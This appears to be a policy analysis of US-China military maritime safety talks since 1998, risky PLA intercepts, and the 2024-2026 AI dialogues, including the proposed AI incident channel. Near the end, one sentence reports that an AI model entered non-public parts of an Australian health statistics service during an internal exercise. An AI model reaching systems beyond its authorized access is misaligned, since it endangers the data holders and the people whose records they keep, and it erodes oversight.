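| Annual, July 1998, Beijing | Rear Admiral Zhao Guojun, deputy chief of staff, PLA Navy | Major General Earl Hailston, director of strategic planning and policy, Pacific Command |
| Special, September 2001, Guam | Major General Zhang Bangdong, deputy director, MND foreign affairs office | Rear Admiral Tom Fellin, commander, US Naval Forces Marianas |
| Annual, April 2002, Shanghai | Rear Admiral Zhou Borong, deputy chief of staff, PLA Navy | Rear Admiral William Sullivan, director of strategic planning and policy, Pacific Command |
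| Annual, November 2024, Qingdao | Rear Admiral Wang Qiang, assistant to the chief of staff, PLA Navy | Major General Jay Bargeron, director of strategic planning and policy, Indo-Pacific Command |

For more than a quarter of a century, the officers in this forum have met counterparts in much the same jobs. Wang's post in 2024 was slightly more junior than Zhao's or Zhou's, though his rank was the same. The American cyber team, by contrast, dealt with a diplomat, a party commissioner and a police minister in about three years.

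The Guam meeting, on the aircraft collision of April 2001, was the exception. It was the only special meeting in the MMCA's first ten years, and China had the MND's foreign affairs office lead it. Once the incident had become a diplomatic problem, Beijing put a military diplomat in charge instead of a naval staff officer. This is only one case, but it suggests that the officers who know most about flying and ship handling may lose the lead when their knowledge is most relevant.

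The delegates who rank below the heads of delegation are closer to the flying and sailing. At Qingdao in 2024, officers from the PLA Navy and Air Force met representatives of Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, Pacific Air Forces and the US Coast Guard, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Air Force Colonel Brian Delamater led the American side at one of the working groups. The same four American organizations took part in Honolulu in November 2025, as Heraldez (2025) reported in *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*. They took part again in May 2026, in a meeting that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) called a forum for "discussions between operators."

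The latest annual session, held in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, followed the same pattern. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reported that the PLA Navy announced the session and that the two sides agreed on topics for 2027. The report did not name the heads of delegation.

### A closer match, with gaps

Unlike Guo Shengkun in the cyber dialogue, the Chinese officers in the maritime talks come from the organizations whose conduct is in dispute. They can explain an encounter from experience. If Americans complain about how Chinese pilots approach a reconnaissance plane, the complaint reaches a headquarters that can change how its forces train.

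It may still not reach the person who ordered the intercept. Since the 2016 military reorganization, the navy and air force headquarters, like the MND, mostly don't direct operations. They recruit, train and equip their forces, while five regional *theater commands*, which report to the CMC, decide how to use them. The Southern Theater Command is responsible for intercepts over the South China Sea, and the Eastern Theater Command for those near Taiwan.

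The two delegations therefore do not quite match. Bargeron worked for the American command that directs operations in the Pacific, while Wang worked for a headquarters that prepares ships and crews for other commanders to use. The gap was narrower before 2016, because the Chinese navy had more control over its own fleets and American delegations sometimes met the fleet commanders too. In April 2002, one delegation met the commander of the East Sea Fleet and toured one of his ships, according to the State Department's Office of International Information Programs (2002).

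How much this matters depends on why crews behave dangerously. If a pilot flies too close because he is badly trained or showing off, navy or air force headquarters is the right place to complain. If he does so because his theater commander wants to discourage American flights, the officers at the MMCA talks can only pass on the complaint, and the commander may be carrying out Beijing's policy.

The theater commanders also meet Americans, but in other settings. General Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theater Command led China's delegation to a 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific defense chiefs in Canada, where it held talks with American representatives, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two defense ministries also have a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026. So the people who sign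 agreements, those who train crews, those who direct missions and those who plan for crises meet the Americans in several separate meetings. A well-run government could connect these conversations, but limited information-sharing between Chinese organizations makes that harder.

The Chinese coast guard and maritime militia are a bigger gap. Pedrozo found that ships and aircraft from two civilian agencies, one for oceanic administration and one for fisheries, carried out most of the harassment of American forces between 2005 and 2009. Neither agency reported to the MND. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels blocked the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, while a PLA Navy ship stood by but did not directly take part. Pedrozo concluded that even a full incidents-at-sea agreement between the two navies would not have covered the ships that blocked the *Impeccable*.

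In 2013 China merged these agencies with others into a single coast guard, and in 2018 it put the coast guard under the People's Armed Police, which, like the PLA Navy, answers to the CMC. The coast guard is still a separate force from the navy. The maritime militia consists largely of fishing crews whom local military and civilian authorities organize and can call on for support. The US Coast Guard has attended the recent MMCA meetings, but American announcements of the meetings mention only the PLA on the Chinese side.

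### The rules of 2014 and 2015

For sixteen years, the MMCA let officers discuss conduct, but they had no shared code to judge it by. The first step toward one came in April 2014, when naval leaders from around the Pacific met in Qingdao and approved a multilateral code for unplanned encounters. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* describes a draft that specified which colors of flare ships should fire in which situations and listed English terms for them to use. The code was not legally binding, and Vice Admiral Xu Hongmeng of the PLA Navy emphasized that following it was voluntary.

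That November, during Obama's visit to Beijing, the two countries announced two memoranda between the Pentagon and the MND. Under the first, each side would notify the other of major military activities. The second set *rules of behavior* for encounters at sea and in the air. It drew on the collision regulations and the Qingdao code, and its detailed annex on ships covered many of the same points as the 1972 agreement, such as keeping a safe distance and not simulating attacks.

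The two ministries did not add an annex on air encounters until September 2015, in time for the same state visit that produced the cyber understanding. Under the annex, pilots should keep a safe separation, fly predictably, and avoid rude language and gestures. Like the 1972 agreement, it sets no minimum distance in feet or meters, so a pilot and the crew he intercepts can honestly disagree about whether he came too close.

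The memoranda are political commitments, whereas the MMCA and the 1972 agreement are formal international agreements. The memoranda also leave each government's position on military activities in the EEZ unchanged. This addresses Pedrozo's worry that China would use rules of conduct to restrict American operations, and it probably made agreement possible. But it also lets American and Chinese crews accept the same rules for an encounter while disagreeing about whether the Americans should be there.

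The rules gave the MMCA's annual meetings a more specific task. In Shanghai in November 2026, the delegations reviewed how the two militaries had carried out the rules-of-behavior memorandum over the past year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The 1972 agreement set a similar task for its own annual meetings. The review still depends on both sides being willing to discuss particular encounters. The rules also apply only to military ships and aircraft, so a Chinese coast guard cutter or militia trawler can block an American ship without breaking them.

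## How well the maritime agreement has worked

The MMCA can be judged by whether the meetings took place and by whether encounters became safer. These are separate tests, because officers can meet every year without pilots flying more carefully. Safety is harder to judge, because most of the published figures come from one side.

### Meetings held and missed

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | Special meeting in Guam, five months after a midair collision |
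| December 14–16, 2020 | China does not attend an online session |
| December 15–17, 2021 | The two sides meet online |
| August 2022 | China cancels the talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| April 2024 | Talks resume with a working group in Hawaii |
| November 6–8, 2024 | Working group and annual session in Qingdao |
| April 2025 | Working group |
| November 18–20, 2025 | Working group and annual session in Honolulu |
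| May 28–29, 2026 | Working group in Hawaii |
| November 18–20, 2026 | Working group and annual session in Shanghai |

The two sides still disagree about what happened in December 2020. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command said in *PLA a 'No-Show' for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020) that the PLA had declined to join a session in that year's agreed program of contacts. Admiral Phil Davidson, who led the command, called this another example of China not honoring its agreements. The Chinese apparently gave no warning, according to The Diplomat's *PLA No-Shows US-China Maritime Safety Talks* (2020). RSIS, a Singapore research school, reported in its notice *U.S. Stood Up by China at Military Safety Meeting* (2020) that an American defense official said it was the first such absence in memory.

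CGTN's *China slams 'irresponsible' U.S. accusation over meeting no-show* (2020) gives the Chinese version. Liu Wensheng, a spokesman for the PLA Navy, said China had sent its proposed topics on November 18. He said the Americans insisted on their own topics, shortened the annual meeting, changed its nature, and pressed China to attend before the two sides had settled the agenda.

Both accounts could be accurate. The agreement requires both sides to accept every agenda item, which supports Liu's account, but it also requires a party that can't take part to give written notice. Davidson urged the PLA to treat the talks as an "operational safety dialogue," so China had probably wanted to discuss something broader, such as whether American forces should be near its coast at all. China raised that subject when the talks resumed a year later, in December 2021, urging the United States to stop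 sending ships and aircraft to the South China Sea, according to the South China Morning Post.

On August 5, 2022, three days after Pelosi landed in Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced that it was canceling the MMCA meetings, talks between theater commanders, and an annual dialogue on defense policy. Someone above the navy almost certainly made the decision, because the announcement came from diplomats and covered several channels.

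The decision to resume talks also came from the two countries' leaders. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military communication at all levels, according to the Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). Defense officials met at the Pentagon the following January, and the maritime working group met in April, CNN (2024) reported. The two sides have held two rounds a year since then. The April 2025 round was the first working-level military meeting of Trump's second term, according to Reuters. The talks continued through that year's trade tensions. Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen during the latest session, which was held in Shanghai, Global Times reported.

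### The collision of April 2001

On April 1, 2001, a PLA Navy F-8 fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where the PLA detained its 24 crew members for 11 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the PLA had started intercepting American reconnaissance flights aggressively in December 2000.

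The MMCA could have been most useful in those first few months, because the Chinese navy led China's delegation and also flew the fighter. But the two sides held no special meeting until after the collision.

The agreement played no visible part in the 2001 EP-3 crisis. American calls to Beijing went unanswered. Jiang Zemin demanded an apology and compensation, which a naval staff officer could not have negotiated. Even Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and retired admiral who had probably proposed the MMCA, had to work out the crew's release with China's foreign ministry.

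Washington shares the blame for the long wait before the Guam meeting. Rumsfeld restricted military contacts that spring and told reporters that "it really wasn't business as usual." The damaged plane did not leave China until July 3.

### The *Impeccable*

In the EP-3 case, the Americans at least had a forum with the right Chinese service. They had no such forum when Chinese vessels blocked the US surveillance ship *Impeccable* in March 2009. The Chinese navy's delegates could have explained why one of the navy's ships was standing by, but they had no power to order the civilian ships involved to leave.

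A dispute over Taiwan also hindered the talks. The PLA had suspended military exchanges after the United States announced arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008, and it did so again after another announcement in January 2010. The Congressional Research Service records that Chinese vessels dangerously harassed American surveillance ships between those suspensions, in March and May 2009.

When the two militaries held a special meeting in Beijing that August, China's defense ministry said the way to prevent such incidents was for the United States to reduce and eventually stop its surveillance. That was very close to the demand Pedrozo feared.

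### The American count of risky intercepts

Collisions are too rare to show whether flying has become safer, so how often aircraft come dangerously close is better evidence. The Pentagon counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft between the fall of 2021 and the fall of 2023, according to the official report quoted in Fox News' *White House steps up effort to repair China relations*. Ely Ratner, then the assistant secretary of defense for the region, put the total at nearly 300 when intercepts of other countries' aircraft were included, according to an account on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit.

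In one of the videos the Pentagon released in October 2023, a Chinese fighter crosses 100 yards in front of an American plane. In another, a fighter speeds toward an American plane and passes under its nose, so that the crew loses sight of it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The count leaves out encounters between ships. In June 2023, for example, a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China's air and maritime coercion*.

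Risky intercepts then became less common. The Department of Defense's 2024 report says that since late 2023 the PLA had made fewer against American aircraft than in the previous two years, but had continued to maneuver unsafely near allied forces. Ratner called the decline "substantial" in CSIS's *A Discussion on the Defense Department's 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) but gave no number. There is little public evidence from more recent years. In April 2026 General Adams of the Defense Intelligence Agency said unsafe Chinese actions had continued, but the examples in The Washington Times (2026) involved one German aircraft and one Australian aircraft.

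These figures have several weaknesses. American officials did not call most of the 180 intercepts "unsafe," a term they keep for the most egregious cases, according to TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site. "Risky" is a looser category, and the United States alone decides which intercepts count. The rules the two militaries agreed on in 2014 and 2015 don't settle which ones should, because they give no minimum distance between aircraft.

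The figure of 180 also means little without the total number of intercepts. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who led the US Air Force in the Pacific, said it was not uncommon for American aircraft to be intercepted ten times a day and that most intercepts were safe, according to The Washington Times (2023). Even at an average of only five a day, there would be about 3,650 intercepts in two years, and 180 would be roughly one in twenty. A fall in the count could mean that Chinese pilots were flying more carefully, or just that they were intercepting fewer planes.

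The count also depends on how carefully crews report close passes. If commanders asked for more careful reporting from 2021 on, the count would have risen even if Chinese pilots flew exactly as before. The Pentagon also had a reason to publicize the number, since it was trying to embarrass Beijing into stopping the passes. These factors make the size of the decline uncertain, but they don't cast doubt on the decline itself, because officials who wanted to criticize China had little reason to invent an improvement.

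### Did the talks make flying safer?

The dates suggest that they did not, or at least not by much.

| Period | Maritime talks | Risky intercepts of American aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2021 to July 2022 | Online session in December 2021 | Frequent |
| August 2022 to fall 2023 | Canceled | Frequent |
| Late 2023 to March 2024 | Still not meeting | Falling |
| April to December 2024 | Working groups in April and November; annual session in November | Well below the level of 2021–2023 |

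The risky flying was already under way when officers met in December 2021, months before China canceled the talks. Unsafe behavior had already declined by the time the talks resumed in April 2024, a senior American military official told reporters that week, according to CNN.

Ratner credited the improvement to the Pentagon's publicity and very senior US–China diplomacy. He did not mention the MMCA. He had run the publicity campaign, so he had some incentive to think it worked. The Pentagon released its videos in October 2023 and Biden met Xi in November, so it is impossible to tell from a decline that began in "late 2023" which mattered more.

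Either way, the change probably came from a decision in Beijing. Ratner had described the intercepts as part of an effort to interfere with American operations, which implies a policy and not a few reckless pilots. The PLA became more careful around American planes but still endangered Australian ones, which is more likely to result from instructions than from general training in safer flying.

The leader's-will explanation predicts this. The talks could still have been useful if officers helped turn a general instruction into specific habits after April 2024, but there is no public evidence that they did.

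### China's explanation

China blames US military operations for the risk of incidents at sea and in the air. In 2021, its defense ministry spokesman called American ships and aircraft in the South China Sea "the source of Sino-US maritime and aerial security risks," according to the South China Morning Post. After the working group met in May 2026, the Chinese navy agreed that better communication could reduce miscalculation, but objected to actions that undermine China's security "under the pretext of freedom of navigation and overflight," according to Reuters' *Chinese and US militaries met in Hawaii, stressed communication, Chinese navy says* (2026).

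*An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea*, by the Chinese think tank SCSPI, which tracks foreign forces in those waters, found that four American aircraft carrier groups entered the South China Sea a total of nine times in 2025. This count measures how often American forces are there, whereas the American count measures how Chinese crews behave near American planes. Each government can therefore publish an accurate number that makes the other look to blame.

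China is right that fewer American flights would mean fewer encounters, but that does not explain why some intercepts are dangerous. By Wilsbach's account, Chinese pilots usually intercept American aircraft safely, so the presence of an American plane does not force them to cross its nose at 100 yards. The Americans' answer is also incomplete. International law may allow surveillance flights, but a government that sends many of them close to a rival's coast accepts that some intercepting pilots will make mistakes.

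Officers at the maritime talks can't settle whether American planes should be in the area, but they can discuss individual passes. At the CSIS event, Michael Chase, who handled China policy at the Pentagon, described the talks as a chance for the Americans to point out unsafe Chinese behavior. He said that China could raise its own complaints but that he did not expect it to find comparable cases. If Chase's view is typical, each delegation expects to raise more complaints than it receives.

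### Who answers when Washington calls

After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense ministry said it had refused Defense Secretary Austin's call because the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere. The refusal was deliberate, so better equipment or a more alert duty officer would not have changed the outcome.

Austin was calling the Chinese defense minister, his counterpart under protocol. But the minister commands no forces and could at most have passed on a message or an explanation from Xi. Later in 2023, one minister was under American sanctions and would not meet Austin because of them, Chase said, and then a corruption investigation left the post empty for a time.

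The officers who do direct Chinese forces were no easier to reach. Admiral John Aquilino, Davidson's successor at Indo-Pacific Command, said in October 2023 that he had been asking to speak with the commanders of the Eastern and Southern Theater Commands for two and a half years, and they had not accepted a single request. The refusals began more than a year before Pelosi's visit, so Aquilino had not held any talks with these commanders when China canceled theater commander talks in August 2022.

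Both commanders refused for a long time, which also suggests that neither was free to decide. A general may need permission to take a call even if he controls his own pilots.

The first call at that level took place in September 2024, ten months after Biden and Xi agreed to restore communication. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who had replaced Aquilino, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command. According to The Standard's *US warns of dangerous moves in PLA talk*, Paparo raised unsafe encounters with American allies and urged the PLA to reconsider its dangerous tactics in the South China Sea. Wu was the right person to hear this because his command directs the Chinese forces there. He also attended a conference of defense chiefs that Paparo hosted in Hawaii later that month.

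The two men used the Defense Telephone Link, the same system on which Austin had failed to get through, according to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), a report by the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department. But their call was arranged in advance, so it doesn't show that Wu would answer an unexpected one an hour after a collision. China refused Austin a meeting that November, and in late 2024 it ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking American officer.

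### A safety channel or a signal

The MMCA may survive because officers discuss only narrow subjects that embarrass nobody, such as signals and distances, so the talks can continue while politicians argue. Or it may be a forum for each side to air grievances, which Beijing suspends to show displeasure.

The strongest support for the first reading is that PLA officers hosted Americans in Qingdao in November 2024, the same month that China refused to let its defense minister meet Austin. Chase said China had typically been less inclined to cancel working-level exchanges than meetings between senior leaders. The Department of War report adds that Beijing values working-level contact as a way to gauge American intentions, so China has a reason to keep talking even if it cares little about safety.

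But in August 2022 China canceled the working-level talks along with the senior ones. The same Department of War report concludes that China treats military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward the United States." Years earlier, the Congressional Research Service similarly found that the PLA suspended contacts and then used the timing of their return as leverage. Chinese statements also link the talks to the state of relations. China Military Online said the November 2026 session was meant to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and to promote healthy military ties. If the meetings serve that purpose, it makes sense to stop them when relations are bad.

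Washington has used contacts in the same way, as Rumsfeld did in 2001. In December 2020, Collin Koh of RSIS called China's absence "baffling," partly because the Trump administration was closing channels that Beijing said it wanted to keep open.

The two readings can be combined. The talks' narrow scope seems to protect them from ordinary quarrels, including the 2025 trade dispute, but not from a decision by China's leaders to punish Washington over Taiwan. Dangerous encounters between American and Chinese crews are also most likely during a quarrel over Taiwan.

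If the officers hold their spring or autumn session on schedule after another event that provokes Beijing as much as Pelosi's visit did, that will be the clearest sign that the channel has become more reliable since 2022, which attendance in calmer years cannot show.

It would also help to know what the officers discuss. According to Xinhua, the November 2025 session reviewed typical cases of encounters at sea and in the air. Chinese accounts of the Shanghai session a year later mention the rules of behavior but not individual cases, though a short press notice may leave them out. The delegations are doing safety work if they compare their records of the same encounter and agree on what went wrong, rather than each reading out a list of grievances that the other rejects. They could publish the number of cases they reviewed together each year while revealing very little about either military.

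Comparing the two theater commands may be the best way to test whether contact changes conduct. Paparo began speaking with Wu, the Southern Theater commander, in September 2024. The Department of War's list of that year's contacts includes no call with the Eastern Theater commander, who is responsible for intercepts near Taiwan. If risky intercepts then fell more over the South China Sea than near Taiwan, reaching the responsible commander probably helped. The Pentagon should have the records to check this, but its published total covers the whole region.

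## Who has spoken for China in AI talks since 2024

China has sent much the same kind of naval officer to the maritime talks since 1998, but for talks on AI it sent diplomats in 2024 and economic officials in 2026.

### Geneva, May 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House listed the agencies on both sides, and Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter, identified the department that led for China.

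| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | Tarun Chhabra, White House senior director for technology and national security; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | The MFA's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
| Other participants | Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department | Ministry of Science and Technology, National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), CAC, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and the office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
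| Police, intelligence or military bodies listed | None | None |

The Chinese list doesn't include the MPS, the MSS or the PLA. But the American list doesn't include the Pentagon, the FBI or any intelligence agency either, so the absence of the Chinese agencies is weak evidence of China's intentions.

The MFA's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI, but China had the diplomats who manage relations with the United States lead its side of the meeting. Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks, with AI safety a secondary concern.

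In American accounts of the meeting, the two sides wanted to discuss different things. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans came to discuss the most extreme dangers of AI, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for the Biden administration, said the talks could achieve less because Beijing had sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.

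Doshi's complaint fits the leadership of the Chinese delegation better than its membership. The CAC attended, as did MIIT, which does much of the technical work behind China's AI rules. Both agencies may have sent junior staff or people from their international offices, or the diplomats may have done most of the talking. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's description of talks on "risk and safety" and with the lack of defense officials on either delegation's list.

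The dispute over chips also had little to do with who represented each side. The Commerce Department, which administers export controls, attended, so the Americans could have discussed the controls, but they did not want to trade chips for promises about safety. If China had sent its best AI engineers, they would probably have had the same instructions to complain about the controls.

Chinese specialists also doubted that the Americans could keep their commitments. Geopolitechs reported that the specialists had little confidence in American regulation because Congress had passed no AI law, companies' commitments were voluntary, and the winner of the next election could undo Biden's executive order.

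### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed on a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, but it is not publicly clear which officials settled its wording. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with the agreement. The dialogue may have put the subject on the agenda, but none of the Chinese bodies listed as taking part has authority over nuclear forces, so somebody else must have approved the statement.

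Xi had the authority to make the promise and, as chair of the CMC, the formal power to order the PLA to keep it. The statement is the clearest case since 2024 in which China's speaker had both. The promise was also easy to make if MacCarthy and Schonander are right that each government already intended to keep humans in charge.

### From Liao Min to He Lifeng

MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of the talks to April 7, 2026. That day, the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. According to Singer, Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. That concern may help explain why the Treasury, an unlikely agency to handle AI diplomacy, took the lead.

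In early May, Bessent was leading the American side, but Beijing had not designated a counterpart, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). The Chinese official involved in the preparations was Liao Min, a vice minister of finance. Sheehan notes that the finance ministry has little direct role in AI policy. It seems to have been involved mainly because it usually deals with the Treasury, which would mean that Washington's choice of negotiator shaped Beijing's.

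Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced on May 19 that they had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. He also expected talks within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm that schedule.

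The talks took four months to begin. In late July, Quartz (2026) reported that the two governments still had not settled who would attend. There were rumors that China might send Cai Qi, but he had no public role. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side when the talks began in New York in September.

He Lifeng was a natural choice if the aim was to match Bessent, since the two already negotiated over trade. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they met on September 20 at the headquarters of JPMorgan, which provided the room but took no part. Bessent brought Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, and He Lifeng brought Li Chenggang, a trade negotiator. None of the four is an AI specialist. Working-level teams continued into the next day and may have included AI specialists, but neither government has published a list of participants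 like the one from Geneva.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism." In that account, AI was one item in the eighth round of trade talks. Yet Greer said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, so a Chinese trade negotiator could discuss AI with the Americans but not the AI trade dispute that mattered most to China.

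The MFA's coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, told a conference in Xi'an in August that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sheehan says the title belongs to the head of the arms control department, which many observers thought should have led in Geneva. So the official with the most obvious diplomatic responsibility for AI still speaks for China in multilateral settings, while an economic leader speaks for it to Washington.

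### What He Lifeng could promise, control and answer for

He Lifeng's clearest advantage over the Geneva diplomats is his authority to make commitments. He is a member of the Politburo and runs the office of the party's commission on financial and economic affairs, which Xi chairs. As a vice premier, he can summon the economic ministries, while a department head at the MFA has to persuade other ministries that a foreign request deserves attention.

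His links to the NDRC are particularly useful. He was its vice chairman and then chairman between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. China's leaders gave the NDRC its coordinating role on AI after ChatGPT appeared, though they never announced this and Sheehan isn't sure how well it works. The NDRC also leads the national plan for spreading AI through the economy and has a large part in decisions on data and computing power. If the Americans wanted a promise about data centers or state support for AI companies, He Lifeng could plausibly make one that the responsible agencies would honor.

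He Lifeng has much less control over the conduct that worries Washington. The CAC runs the mandatory registration and testing of models before release, and it answers to the party commission led by Cai Qi, who outranks He Lifeng because he sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. If Bessent asked for tougher tests of a model's hacking ability, He Lifeng would have to persuade Cai's commission rather than just pass on an order.

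Before the New York talks, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). It would be even harder for He Lifeng to speak for China on this subject, because his economic portfolio covers neither the PLA nor the MSS, which Sheehan says also takes part in testing models for cyber vulnerabilities. He could usefully take an American complaint to Xi, but so could other members of the Politburo.

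Some of the conduct may be beyond any official's control. Almost all of China's leading models are *open source* in the loose sense common in AI, meaning anyone can download and modify them. Once a company publishes such a model, Beijing can order it to take down the files but can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors therefore depends on decisions the CAC and the companies make before release.

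He Lifeng may have no more authority to respond than the MFA does. Diplomats routinely handle emergencies, and the American ambassador dealt with the MFA after the 2001 aircraft collision. He Lifeng is a vice premier who meets Bessent every few months, and neither he nor his trade negotiators are on call for emergencies. The cybersecurity coordinator CNCERT might staff an alert desk, but it is under the CAC and thus outside He Lifeng's main chain of authority.

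### The same doubts about the Treasury

Like He Lifeng, Bessent has a senior economic post, direct access to his president and little authority over the people who build or test AI. In May he praised American AI companies for cooperating with the government voluntarily. Because their cooperation is voluntary, he cannot promise what they will do.

Bessent also does not control chip policy. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but he played them down after the trip, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that is how the administration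 works, Bessent has authority only as long as Trump agrees with him.

Officials outside the dialogue have also set limits on it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But the MFA wants a large role for the United Nations. He Lifeng and Bessent may find it easier to talk than the officials responsible for AI in each capital would, because they can leave the argument over global institutions to others.

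### The incident channel

At the September 20 meeting, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect its national security. He called for a move "from opaque to more transparency," according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), and described the notifications as a way to communicate, not a treaty. Chinese officials did not say that day whether they accepted. Li Chenggang said only that the talks had been "not bad" and had covered AI.

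Later that week, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Xinhua also reported the agreement on a channel, so the plan itself isn't in dispute. The White House did not say what would count as an incident, and the two sides did not settle most practical details.

Bessent gave the fullest public description in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the Treasury released on November 10. He said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They were also setting up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

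The phrase "involving its models" means that a government would report trouble only with its own country's systems. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Nobody outside the two governments can tell from the terms announced so far whether Washington would be expected to report such an incident to Beijing.

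By November 17, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what the recipient of an alert should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The governments had promised another exchange by the end of November but had not announced a separate date for it. They may have counted the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent said would advance the dialogue, as that exchange.

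The channel shows no public sign of operating. He Lifeng is still the most senior Chinese official known to have led the AI talks, but that doesn't establish whom an American official should contact.

### Two accounts of what was agreed

American and Chinese officials have agreed that they are talking. They have described the content quite differently.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
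|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors, with talks in four to eight weeks | Constructive exchanges and an agreement to hold a dialogue, with no topics or dates |
| New York talks, September 2026 | A proposal to report AI incidents that could affect national security | AI-related issues, discussed within trade consultations |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel |
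| Before Shenzhen, November 2026 | Work on testing before release, human judgment and incident alerts | No comparable list of topics |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | AI always under human control |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry kept calling it AI. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report on Bessent's November speech, also called it AI. The report mentioned the dialogue but not the alert channel or the exchange on testing. The omission is not a denial, because a short story about a gala dinner has to leave things out and Xinhua had reported the channel in September. Still, China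 has not publicly committed itself to the work program that Bessent described.

American officials have reason to be specific because they want to show results from summits. Bessent had called the AI talks one of the most important achievements of the May visit. Chinese officials may be waiting for instructions, or may not have accepted the American agenda. In 2015, by contrast, the Chinese foreign ministry published the central promise on hacking in almost the same words as the Americans.

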